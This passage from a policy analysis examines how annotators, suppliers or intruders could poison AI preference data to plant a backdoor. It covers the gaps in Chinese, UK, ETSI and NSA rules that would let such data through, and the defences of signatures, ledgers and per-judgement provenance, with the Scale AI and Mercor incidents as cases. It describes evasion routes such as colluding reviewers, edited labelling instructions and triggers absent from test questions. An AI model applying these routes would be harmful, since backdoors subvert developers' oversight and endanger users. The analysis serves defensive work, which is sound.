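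Developers could avoid much of this conflict by disclosing some information publicly and some only to a regulator. They could tell the public whether they check commissioned data for tampering, which would give an attacker little help if the methods stayed private. They could give suppliers' names to a regulator, which would contact a supplier's other customers when one customer found a problem. In the EU, the AI Office would be the natural recipient, but the standard form for the confidential technical file has no field for suppliers' names either.

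## China's standards for data annotation

Chinese standards regulate the labelling step, which the EU's rules mention only briefly. They require a second person to approve every safety-related label, so an honest reviewer would probably catch most of the 500 reversals in the example batch. But the standards are formally voluntary, and their only clause on filtering out poisoned data is optional. A group that included the reviewers could also still get the reversals through.

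### One regulation and three standards

The binding text is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). It applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, and exempts those that only research or use the technology without offering it to the public. Article 7 requires effective measures to improve the quality of training data, including its accuracy. Article 8 requires developers that use human labelling to write clear rules for it, assess the quality of the labels, spot-check them and train the annotators. Neither article mentions poisoning. A developer that never checked its comparisons would breach Article 8, but one that spot-checked them and missed the 500 poisoned ones probably would not.

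The detailed requirements are in three national standards that took effect on 1 November 2025. China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) issued them with the national standards body. GB/T 45674, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能数据标注安全规范* (2025), covers data annotation. GB/T 45652, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), covers data for pretraining and later training, including alignment. GB/T 45654, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), sets basic security requirements for public AI services.

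The annotation standard clearly covers preference data, which it defines as scores or rankings of several answers to the same prompt. One of its examples closely resembles the example batch: the prompt is a request for help downloading pirated software, the answer marked as good is a refusal, and the answer marked as bad gives download addresses. Swapping the two marks would turn the example into a poisoned record.

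Most of the duties fall on the "annotation organiser", the person or institution that organises the annotators and is directly responsible for the quality of their work. An outside data supplier counts as an annotation organiser. The service standard places similar duties on the developer, so a developer that outsources the labelling remains responsible for it.

### Rules for annotators and platforms

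Annotators must complete security training and pass an exam before they start work, and the organiser must suspend or disqualify anyone who later fails a repeat exam. This should reduce careless errors but will do little to stop a saboteur, who can also learn the rules and pass the exam.

The organiser must divide the staff into four roles: labellers, reviewers who check the labels, arbitrators who settle disagreements, and supervisors who sample everyone's work. Nobody may label and review the same task. The platform must log users' actions in enough detail to trace how the data was processed. When someone corrects a label, the organiser must record both versions, who made each one, and when the label was changed. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act does not expressly require anything this specific.

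The organiser must control who enters any site where annotators work together, and must secure the devices and connections of those who work remotely. It must also withdraw access from annotators who leave or lose their qualification.

The standards require the organiser to manually spot-check each batch of "functional" labels, which teach a model to perform tasks. The check is stricter for safety labels, which teach a model to answer safely, because at least one reviewer must approve every record. In safety-related preference data, the answer marked as better must not contain any of the risky content the standards list.

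### Reviewing the 500 reversals

The comparisons in the example batch concern harmful requests, so they are safety labels. Each reversal breaks an explicit rule because it marks the harmful answer as preferred. An annotator would therefore find it difficult to pass off a reversal as an honest preference for helpfulness.

Reviewing every safety label is also efficient. The annotation standard recommends that safety labels make up at least 3 per cent of a dataset. If the batch contains 3,000 of them, reviewers who read them all will see all 500 reversals. A random check of 3,000 records from the whole batch would include about 15 reversals.

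A lone annotator would therefore need honest reviewers to approve all 500 reversals by mistake. A group would need fewer mistakes if some of its members were reviewers. If one reviewer in 20 belonged to the group and the platform assigned reviews at random, honest reviewers would still receive about 475 of the reversals. But the standard does not require random assignment, and a group that could choose its own reviewers might get all 500 approved.

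A later check offers some protection against such a group. Randomly chosen annotators who did not work on the batch must verify the results, but they may examine only a sample and would probably find just a few of the reversals. The correction records would then contain the same phrase and perhaps the same few names, though the standard doesn't require anyone to look for such patterns.

An intruder who controls the platform could change the labels after the reviewers had finished. The logs might show the change, unless the intruder altered them too. The annotation standard does not require anyone to compare the approved file with the delivered one. The supplier's own managers would be even harder to stop, because they appoint people to all four roles and keep the records.

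If more than 5 per cent of a batch's safety labels fail the safety check, the organiser must discard the batch. In a batch with 3,000 safety labels, the 500 reversals make up nearly 17 per cent, so the organiser would have to discard the batch if the check found them all. In a batch with 10,000, they make up exactly 5 per cent, so the organiser would have to discard it only if other safety labels also failed. The rule also gives a supplier a reason to prefer lenient reviewers, since strict ones could cause it to lose a whole batch.

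The recruitment version of the attack would face much weaker checks. Comparisons between two assessments of a job applicant are functional labels, so the organiser only has to spot-check them.

### Counting unlawful content

Several of the best-known thresholds in the Chinese standards measure only the share of unlawful or harmful content in training data. A developer may not use a source, such as a website, a supplier or an open dataset, if more than 5 per cent of its sampled content is unlawful or harmful. Under the service standard's assessment method, an assessor also checks by hand at least 4,000 items of each type of training data, such as text or images, and at least 96 per cent must be free of such content. An automated check covers at least a tenth of the data and requires 98 per cent to be free of it.

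The example batch would pass, because the reversals would make up only 0.5 per cent even if the assessor counted them all as unlawful content. More fundamentally, the reversals change only the labels, so measuring how much harmful text a dataset contains cannot reveal them.

Tests of the finished model could also miss a backdoor. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of test questions and refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse. A backdoored model could meet both targets if none of the questions contained the trigger phrase.

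### The clauses on poisoning and backdoors

The annotation standard mentions data poisoning once, in its overview, as one of the problems it is meant to address. The training-data standard describes two kinds of attack. In one, the attacker adds many wrong labels to make the model worse overall. In the other, the attacker adds data with particular features so that the model gives wrong outputs for particular inputs. The second description fits a backdoor.

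The clause says developers "should" test for both and repair or remove the poisoned data. In Chinese standards, "should" is weaker than "shall". The standard's assessment method also lists the check as optional, so a developer that never looked for poisoned data could still pass.

The service standard is stricter about the finished model, which developers must test regularly for backdoors. They must deal with any they find, for example through further fine-tuning. The assessor checks that the developer has a plan and records of the tests, but the standard does not prescribe a method or a detection rate. The two-stage experiments suggest that further fine-tuning may fail if the new data is also poisoned.

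The rules on provenance would help more after an attack. A developer that obtains data from an outside organisation must keep the contract and record the organisation's name, including in the metadata for individual samples. Someone who later discovered the trigger phrase could search the data for it and see which supplier had delivered the matching records. For data written by an AI service, the developer must record the service's provider and version, which could help trace hidden traits back to the model that passed them on.

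Developers may not use commercial data if the seller cannot provide assurances and evidence about the data's source, quality and security. This could exclude a careless supplier, but a dishonest one can sign a false assurance.

### How voluntary standards acquire force

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard. However, Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The service standard supports the filing process, according to its introduction, so a developer launching a public chatbot has a strong reason to follow the standard.

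A supplier has less reason to follow the annotation standard, because it does not file anything for its customers' chatbots and the service standard only suggests using the two standards together. A developer can write the supplier's duties into their contract. To check role separation, the service standard's assessment method requires an assessor to look at at least ten task logs or similar documents. Ten would be enough to confirm that a procedure exists, but probably not to find a group that is evading it.

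CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation of the service standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It includes a note expressing doubt about whether regulators can enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition and rapid model releases in China. Under the Interim Measures, regulators can warn a developer, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Other laws may carry further penalties.

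Duties to report are limited. Article 14 requires developers that discover illegal content to correct the model and inform the authorities. It would probably apply once a backdoor had produced such content, but is much less likely to apply to a developer that finds the 500 reversals before training. The annotation standard requires a procedure for responding to security incidents and notifying others, but does not specify who must be told.

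### Enforcement in 2026

The authorities have started to mention poisoning by name. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, began a campaign against AI misuse that included data poisoning among its targets. By July it had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed nine open datasets for breaking the rules, according to 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The announcement does not specify the datasets' violations. According to the same announcement, regulators in Zhejiang province ordered improvements on poisoning, and the developer DeepSeek added anomaly detection to its data collection and preparation. Anomaly detection might catch crude attacks, but the poisoned comparisons in published experiments did not stand out as anomalies.

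The campaign's second phase targeted false information, impersonation and content harmful to minors. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that the makers of several leading chatbots, including Doubao and Qwen, had tightened their review of training content. The article does not mention poisoned labels.

Public warnings in China have mostly concerned false facts. 陈 (2025), in *AI也可能被“投毒”*, an article in a state-run popular science newspaper, warned of wrong diagnoses and fake investments. State television's annual consumer-rights programme featured a marketing firm that invented a smart wristband and published more than ten articles promoting it. Within two hours, several chatbots were recommending it. 陈 and 王 (2026), both of Nankai University, describe this in *守住数据安全底线，推动人工智能有序发展* as poisoning of the web pages that chatbots search, which did not require changing any labels.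 They also find the division of responsibility between developers, labelling firms and others unclear, and want firmer duties for labelling contractors.

On 6 December the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security published findings from its 2026 inspections of AI models and services that had completed their filing. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* that more than 60 per cent of the companies inspected had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data. The bureau did not name the companies or publish their total number. The figure suggests widespread non-compliance, but it combines several kinds of problem and is not evidence of sabotage.

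每日经济新闻's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau called filing an entry procedure, not proof of security. The bureau also warned that a written policy could count against a company that cannot prove it followed the policy. A developer that has rules on separate reviewers but no records of their work could therefore have those rules count against it. A company that builds on a filed model must still register and assess its own service, even though it normally cannot inspect the comparisons used to train that model.

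### Without the political aim

Much of this system exists to control political content. The service standard's list of 31 risks begins with inciting the overthrow of the state and the socialist system, then harm to national security and the country's image. Developers following its assessment method need at least 200 blocked keywords for each risk in the list's first group, which includes these, but only 100 for each form of discrimination. CSET's *National Standard of the People’s Republic of China*, a translation of the draft annotation standard, notes that "safety" in the draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

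The police bureau found that most operators still focus on preventing unacceptable output and lack verifiable control over how data moves and is used. Controlling output is therefore a poor substitute for controlling training data, and the keyword lists and content thresholds would add little to a system designed to prevent poisoning.

Separate reviewers, detailed logs, supplier records and backdoor tests do not depend on the political list. The list does determine which safety labels receive a full review, but another country could substitute its own list, with weapons, fraud and cyberattacks at the top. That country would also have to decide whether to include risks such as insecure computer code, which the Chinese list does not name and which may therefore receive only spot checks.

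Even with a better list, these controls only enforce the written labelling rules. If a government pressed a supplier to favour certain answers and the supplier added that to its labelling instructions, honest reviewers would approve the labels that followed the instructions and reject the rest.

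## Voluntary security codes and provenance records

Several Western security codes, all voluntary, explicitly name data poisoning, and one advises developers to sign the data they use for alignment. A developer could follow these codes carefully and still train on the example batch, because the annotators reversed the 500 labels before anyone signed the file, and a signature shows only that a file hasn't changed since it was signed. Provenance records are more useful after the poisoning is discovered, because they can identify who reversed the labels, so that the developer can remove everything else those people judged.

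### The British code and its European successor

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles and separates requirements, marked "shall", from recommendations, marked "should". The whole code is voluntary, so even its requirements bind only organisations that choose to follow it. It addresses developers, organisations that run AI systems, and "data custodians", who control permissions for a model's data and the data's integrity. A data supplier fits the description of a data custodian while it holds the comparisons. But the code says that companies that sell models or components without helping to develop or deploy them are unlikely to be in scope. A seller of ready-made datasets could claim to be one of these companies.

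The code defines data poisoning as introducing malicious data into training datasets. Unlike Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, this definition does not mention authorisation, so it covers annotators with valid logins. Developers and data custodians must apply "checks and sanitisation" to data. They must repeat them when they revise a model in response to user feedback, a duty relevant to users who manipulate ratings.

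The code does not specify what the checks should look for. Sotiropoulos's government-commissioned *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* suggests that a large language model company scan its text for bias, offensive language and duplicates, but none of these scans would find a reversed label.

The provisions on records are weakest for alignment data. The code requires developers to keep an audit trail that covers dataset management, but does not specify what the trail must contain. It recommends, but does not require, that they document the sources of their training data, including fine-tuning data and human feedback. The only record-keeping requirement that mentions poisoning covers data from public sources. The code's reason is that developers will probably discover poisoned data after training, if at all, but this reason applies equally to private preference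 comparisons.

Developers that work with an external provider must carry out due diligence and should ensure that the provider follows the code. Sotiropoulos suggests asking data providers for assurances that they handle data responsibly and securely. He also suggests keeping contact details for the providers of commercial datasets, which would at least let a developer contact the provider about the 500 reversals.

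The standards body ETSI used the code as the basis for a European standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The standard repeats the code's provisions on data, suppliers and records almost word for word, and divides them into requirements and recommendations in the same way. It leaves out the British passage about vendors, so a seller of ready-made datasets would find it harder to argue that the standard doesn't cover them.

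ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. This gives it more standing but doesn't oblige any developer to follow it. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations. Nothing in the entry suggests that following the standard would give developers the presumption of compliance that the EU's draft standards for high-risk systems are meant to provide. A customer can still make the standard binding through a contract, and ETSI has published a companion specification for assessing whether systems conform to it.

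### The American guidance

The most specific advice on alignment data is in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with security agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It recommends digitally signing the original data used in fine-tuning, alignment and reinforcement learning from human feedback, and having anyone who later revises the data sign the revision. It also recommends a signed, append-only ledger of changes, so that no single organisation can alter the data unnoticed.

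Its main audience is organisations that use AI, including defence contractors, US federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the announcement by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says only that these organisations "are encouraged to review" it. Most of them never see a model's preference data. For such cases, the guidance suggests requiring certification from the companies that supply models and datasets, but the certificate would state only that the data contains no *known* compromised material. A supplier could sign it honestly if it had not noticed the 500 reversals, or dishonestly if its own managers had planted them.

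Two other pieces of advice in the guidance are poorly suited to backdoors. When there are few poisoned examples, the guidance recommends adding clean data until it outnumbers them, but the fine-tuning experiments described earlier suggest that this does little against a backdoor. It also recommends treating abrupt changes in a model's performance as a likely sign of attack and gradual ones as natural drift, but a backdoor may not change performance at all until someone uses the trigger phrase.

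*Adversarial Machine Learning*, published by NIST, the US standards institute, is a taxonomy of attacks, not a code of conduct. In it, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note that poisoning can affect both instruction tuning and learning from human feedback, where developers may deliberately collect data from many people. They also explain that research on targeted poisoning has mostly studied the harder case in which the attacker can't change the labels, since an attacker who controls them can simply supply wrong ones. Much of that research is a poor guide to the example batch, because annotators control the labels by definition.

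The taxonomy recommends access controls, data cleaning and proof of a dataset's origin and integrity, but it calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against". It is meant for people who design, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems. It states that it has no force of law and creates no legal defence, so a developer who followed it could still be liable.

### Documents that describe a whole dataset

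Older proposals for documenting data had other aims. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposed a set of questions for a dataset's creators about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and how others should use it. A 2026 textbook, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra), still includes datasheets in its chapter on provenance. An honest datasheet for the example batch might say that contractors judged pairs of answers over six weeks under written instructions. That would help a buyer decide whether the data suited their purpose, but it wouldn't reveal the poisoning, because the same statements would be true of an unpoisoned batch.

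The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published provenance standards in 2024 with a more uniform set of fields. The fields include who issued a dataset, when and how its contents were produced, and what licence and restrictions apply. The issuer and dates would help someone trace a poisoned batch. However, these fields also describe the dataset as a whole, and the people who reversed the labels would not appear in them.

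A bill of materials for AI works at a still higher level. Sotiropoulos defines it as an inventory of the models, datasets, parameters and training configurations behind a system. The example batch would be one entry in it. He recommends that a small organisation releasing an open model publish a signed bill of materials in a machine-readable format such as CycloneDX, but treats the inventory as optional for a company making a fraud detection system.

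Such an inventory could help where the EU's public summaries of training content do not. If three developers bought the same file and each published the file's digital fingerprint, one could warn the others about it without naming the supplier. A supplier could defeat this by sending each customer a slightly different file, unless the developers also compared fingerprints of individual records.

### How a hash and a signature work

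The fingerprint is called a cryptographic hash. A hash function takes a file of any length and produces a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, Sotiropoulos's example, breaks the file into blocks, scrambles each one together with the result so far, and ends with 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change to the file gives a very different one. Changing "hello" to "Hello" flips a single bit, but the start of the SHA-256 hash changes from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3.

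Nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. With such a method, a dishonest supplier could prepare a clean batch and a poisoned one with the same hash, show a reviewer the clean batch and deliver the poisoned one.

A hash alone does not stop an intruder who can replace both the batch and the hash published beside it. A digital signature deals with this by tying the hash to a secret:

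1. The supplier creates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives out. A trusted certificate authority can confirm that the public key really belongs to the supplier.
2. The supplier computes the hash of the finished batch $D$, written $h = H(D)$.
3. It combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature, $s = \mathrm{Sign}(h, k_{\text{private}})$, and sends the batch and the signature to the developer.
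4. The developer receives a file $D'$, which may or may not be identical to $D$, and computes $H(D')$ for itself.
5. It runs $\mathrm{Verify}(H(D'), s, k_{\text{public}})$. The check succeeds only if the file has the same hash as the one the supplier signed.

Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but creating a valid one should require the private key. The NSA's guidance recommends signature methods designed to withstand quantum computers, which could be used to forge some older types of signature.

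### Signing the example batch

Suppose the annotators finish a batch and the supplier signs it on Friday, and the developer downloads it on Monday. If an intruder reverses 500 labels on Saturday, the file's hash changes. The developer's check then fails, and the developer can reject the batch without knowing which labels are wrong.

If the intruder had broken in on Thursday, the supplier would have signed the poisoned file and it would have passed the check. The same happens when annotators reverse the labels as they work. In both cases, the record is valid but the data is poisoned. The supplier's managers could do this even more easily, because they control the private key and can sign any file they like. The NSA similarly says that content credentials, a kind of signed label for media files, cannot by themselves show whether the content is true.

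An employee of the developer would have to act after Monday. The guidance recommends checking the stored data again whenever a training run opens it, and stopping the run if the check fails. An employee with permission to sign revisions could still revise the data, but the revision would carry that person's signature.

Signing each judgement as the annotator submits it would close most of the gap before Friday evening. The Thursday intruder would then leave 500 records whose signatures no longer matched. A ledger can also show whether someone has deleted or replaced whole records. Each entry's hash covers both the new record $r_i$ and the hash of the entry before it:

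$$h_i = H(r_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

The symbol $\|$ means the two are joined end to end. If someone alters record 40,000 in a ledger of 100,000, the hashes of that record and all 60,000 later entries change. The supplier could recompute them all and hide the alteration, so the developer needs its own copy of the latest hash. Batches often arrive weekly, and each delivery would be a convenient time for the supplier to send the hash.

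None of these measures detects a false judgement when an annotator makes it, or proves who made the judgement. If an annotator hands the work to an AI, as OpenAI contractors reportedly did, the signature still names the annotator.

### What a preference record would need

A provenance record helps against an attack by annotators only if it describes each comparison separately. The table lists the most useful fields and the closest provisions in the codes and standards, including the Chinese ones described earlier.

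| Field | What it could show about the 500 reversals | Closest existing provision |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator's pseudonym | whether a few people made them all | China's annotation standard, through its activity logs |
| Time of judgement | whether those people worked together | the same logs |
| Version of the instructions | whether an honest reading could explain the verdicts | datasheets, but only for the dataset as a whole |
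| Writer of the prompt | who put the phrase into the prompts | none that asks for it by name |
| Reviewer | who approved the reversals | China's annotation standard, through its logs |
| Later edits, with both labels | whether someone changed the verdict afterwards | NSA (signed revisions) and China's annotation standard |
| Supplier | which company to contact | ETSI and the UK government (sources, as a recommendation); China's training-data standard (a requirement) |
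| Model behind any generated text | which model might have passed on a hidden trait | China's training-data standard |

The British guidance comes close to recommending a record of later edits to labels. Sotiropoulos recommends logging who made each change and when, but for prompts, model parameters and configurations rather than labels. A similar log for labels would take little extra effort to design.

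Combining the Chinese logs with the American signatures would cover most of the table. The logs identify who made and reviewed each label, and the signatures make the logs harder to rewrite. The combined record would still omit the writer of each prompt, which matters because the attack depends on a phrase in 500 prompts. It would also omit the instructions, and the annotators' best defence would be that these were ambiguous.

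### Finding the rest of a saboteur's work

Suppose 50 annotators judged 2,000 comparisons each, and five of them made 100 reversals each. After release, someone discovers the phrase. The developer can then find all 500 poisoned comparisons with a text search, without provenance records. But the same five people may have planted a second, undiscovered phrase. If the records link each judgement to a pseudonym, the developer can discard all 10,000 of their comparisons. This removes any other reversals by those five, but it also discards a tenth of the batch, most of it probably honest work.

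The records could also help identify saboteurs before training. If honest annotators are wrong 10 per cent of the time, each saboteur's error rate is about 14.5 per cent. Rechecking about 310 of one person's comparisons would usually reveal the difference, whereas detecting it in the batch as a whole would take more than 20,000 rechecks. (Both figures allow a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 20 per cent chance of a miss.) Checking all 50 people would take 15,500 rechecks, catch about four of the five saboteurs and wrongly flag about two honest annotators. In practice there would be more false alarms, because honest error rates vary from person to person, so a flag should prompt a closer look at someone's work rather than an accusation.

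Deleting the comparisons does not repair a model that has already learned from them. Vassilev and colleagues, discussing privacy, describe two ways to remove the influence of particular records. Exact methods retrain the model from the beginning or from a saved earlier version. Approximate methods adjust the finished model's parameters, which takes less computing power but gives weaker guarantees.

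Exact retraining looks much safer for dealing with a backdoor. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence community research programme, that removing a known backdoor without harming the model's normal performance remains an unsolved problem. Existing methods can weaken the backdoor, but a defender cannot be sure that the model is clean.

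Preference training comes after pretraining, so a developer that saved the model from before it was trained on the poisoned comparisons doesn't have to repeat pretraining. It can return to that version, train a new reward model if it uses one, and continue with the remaining 90,000 comparisons. Sotiropoulos recommends that large model companies keep training datasets and fine-tuning checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) for this kind of recovery. If the same supplier also delivered fine-tuning data, the developer may have to return to an even earlier version, since backdoors planted in two stages can reinforce each other. It would also need to know which later models were trained on the poisoned model's answers.

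Removing some annotators' work can change many of the majority verdicts on harm, as the study by Ghafouri and colleagues showed. A developer that removes five people's work should therefore check whether it has also removed a point of view, and have other annotators judge the affected prompts again.

### Records and the annotators' privacy

Annotators could reasonably object to such records. A file that shows who made every judgement, and when, also shows how fast each person works, when they take breaks and how often they disagree with colleagues. A supplier could use it to cut pay or dismiss slow workers. If the comparisons concern politics or religion, the file could also reveal something about the annotators' opinions, and a government might demand it.

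Pseudonyms only partly protect people's identities. A supplier that keeps a list linking pseudonyms to names can still identify everyone, and the UK government warns in its code that pseudonymised data may still fall under data protection law. Even without the list, a detailed pattern of working hours could identify someone.

The objection supports limiting the records more strongly than it supports having none. A platform that pays people by the task already has to know who did which task. The extra risk comes mostly from keeping that information longer, sharing it with developers and using it for other purposes, all of which can be limited. The developer could receive a different pseudonym for the same person on each project, with times rounded to the day. It could still remove one contributor's labels, although rounded times make coordination harder to spot. The supplier could hold the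 list of names under a contract that forbids using it to set pay or measure productivity, and open it only for a documented investigation.

That arrangement fails if the supplier's managers are the suspects, since they could conceal the real culprit or blame an innocent annotator. An independent third party could hold the list instead, at some extra cost. It is harder to decide how long to keep the list. A backdoor may stay hidden for as long as the model is in use, but the annotators have an interest in having the list deleted as soon as they finish the job. One compromise is to delete the names after a fixed period and keep the pseudonyms for the life of the model. The developer could then still remove a saboteur's work, even after it could no longer identify the saboteur.

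## Auditing data suppliers: Scale AI and Mercor

Two large data suppliers, Scale AI and Mercor, have had failures that a saboteur could have exploited. News reports describe openly accessible client documents and unvetted contributors at Scale, and hackers broke into Mercor in spring 2026. Nobody has shown that anyone poisoned labels at either company. However, public accounts mention no independent check of the labels, and neither Illinois's new audit law nor the EU's rules would require a supplier to have one.

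### Open files and spam at Scale AI

In June 2025, the month Meta agreed to buy 49 per cent of Scale for about $14 billion, Business Insider reported that Scale kept project documents for clients including Meta, Google and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. The reporters found thousands of pages in 85 documents. Scale said it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing documents publicly.

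An attacker who read such files would learn how a client wants answers judged, but editing them could do much more harm. If an editable file held the annotators' instructions, an outsider could add a rule favouring compliant answers whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase, and honest annotators would apply it. Comparing their judgments would not reveal the tampering, because they would all be following the same rule. There is no evidence that anyone did this at Scale, and Google Docs keeps an edit history that the company could search.

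Scale AI's Bulba Experts programme was supposed to use people with specialist knowledge to help train Google's models. According to internal documents obtained by the magazine *Inc.* and summarised in Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors submitted gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT between March 2023 and April 2024. A former manager who reviewed the work said there were no background checks and nobody verified the degrees clients had asked for. The manager also recalled that Scale once assigned 800 spammers to the team at the same time. Some contributors whom Scale had removed used a VPN, which hides a user's location, to return.

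A Scale spokesperson told *Inc.* that the story contained many inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to detect and remove spam before delivering anything to customers. The public evidence doesn't show how much spam reached Google. Spam is not poisoning, but a saboteur could have entered through the same gap, and a filter for gibberish would not catch a reversed label.

The loss of customers is not evidence of tampering either. Metz (2025) reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* OpenAI's withdrawal on 19 June, a few days before Business Insider's report on the open files. Google also left after the Meta deal. Meta's rivals had a commercial reason to stop sending projects to a company that Meta half owned.

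### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits lawyers, doctors and other specialists to write and judge training data. The attack that reached it began with other companies' software: Trivy, which scans code for security problems, and LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to AI models. Programmers download LiteLLM about 95 million times a month.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain how the attackers got from Trivy to LiteLLM. LiteLLM's automated release system ran the Trivy scanner without specifying a version, so it picked up one that attackers had altered. The altered scanner took the passwords for publishing LiteLLM, which every step of the release process could read. On 24 March 2026, the attackers used those passwords to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. PyPI quarantined both versions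 after about 40 minutes.

That was long enough to do a lot of damage. The malicious versions searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to the attackers, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. One version ran whenever Python started on an affected machine, even if nobody was using LiteLLM. (Some accounts date the attack to 27 March. On that day the same campaign reached another package, Telnyx, which may explain the confusion.)

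Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack and hired outside forensic experts, but declined to tell TechCrunch whether anyone had accessed, stolen or misused customers' or contractors' data. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have Mercor's data and published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports the gang's claim of up to four terabytes, while The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* mentions hundreds of gigabytes. It is unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, since researchers link the LiteLLM attack to another group, TeamPCP.

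The samples make theft very likely, but the evidence for its extent comes mainly from the extortionists' own claims. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports, citing *Wired*, that the attackers may have obtained clients' data selection criteria and labelling protocols. These would help a saboteur by bringing their knowledge closer to that of the well-informed attackers in the poisoning experiments.

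Nothing in the public record suggests the intruders changed any labels. An extortion gang wants its victim to know about a break-in, which a saboteur would try to hide. But the malware looked for database passwords, which often allow someone to change data as well as read it. Mercor's statements to the press do not mention a check for altered labels. A customer that had kept the hash of each batch delivered before 24 March could confirm that its copies were unchanged. A batch still in production that day could be checked only against signed individual judgements or a separate copy.

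### How Mercor's clients reacted

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running, and The Next Web found no public comment from Anthropic in early April. Meta had still not resumed work by 22 July, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Dina (2026) writes in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor lost Meta as a client because of the breach. The reported concern was trade secrets, and no client has said publicly that it was worried about corrupted data.

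Mercor's business grew anyway. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than in all of 2025. About 91 per cent came from companies that make foundation models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among its top customers. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Losing Meta must have hurt, but the market as a whole has given suppliers little reason to fear a breach.

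People whose personal data was at risk sued Mercor, and Bindley (2026), in *USA: AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices*, counted at least seven class actions by late April. In one complaint, the plaintiffs ask the court to order annual independent security audits of Mercor, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. Such an order would legally require a data supplier to undergo outside audits. But the complaint is about identity theft, so the auditors would presumably check how Mercor protects people's documents and could ignore the comparisons used for alignment.

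### What security certificates examine

Companies that buy data or software often ask suppliers for one of two security credentials. One is a SOC 2 report, an accountant's opinion on a company's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over several months. The other credential is certification to ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. A certification body checks that the company has assessed its risks, chosen suitable controls and kept its security management system running, then returns for regular follow-up audits.

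Both are relevant to some of the failures at Scale and Mercor. An auditor might ask who can open or edit a client's documents, how quickly the company withdraws access from people who leave, or where it stores passwords. The standard controls in ISO/IEC 27001 also include background screening. However, the company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers and can leave out a control if it gives a reason. A certificate might therefore cover the platform and its engineers but not the thousands of contractors who use it.

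Neither credential covers whether the labels are honest. The closest check is SOC 2's optional processing integrity category, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. The auditor could test whether the platform stores each judgement exactly as the annotator entered it, but the 500 reversals in the example batch would pass because the platform recorded them correctly.

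Credentials do not guarantee good security either. LiteLLM's website advertised both SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 when the attackers struck, despite the exposed passwords and the unfixed version of Trivy. Delve, the firm that had helped LiteLLM obtain these credentials, faced anonymous accusations of producing fake compliance reports. TechInformed reports that Delve denied this and said independent licensed auditors issue all final reports. Dholakia writes in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that LiteLLM has since started again with another compliance firm and is looking for independent auditors. It would be unfair to judge all certificates by this one, but a buyer who only looks for the logo on a supplier's website can't tell whether the audit was careful.

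### A random sample of 400

The obvious alternative is to examine the data. Suppose an auditor draws 400 comparisons at random from the example batch, in which half a per cent of labels are reversed. The chance that the sample contains at least one reversal is

$$1 - 0.995^{400} \approx 0.87.$$

This looks reassuring, but it assumes that the auditor recognises a reversal on sight. That may be nearly true when the rejected answer is a clear refusal and the preferred one explains how to make a weapon. It is much less true in the recruitment version of the attack, where both answers may look plausible. If the auditor recognises only one reversal in 20 as wrong, the chance of finding any falls to

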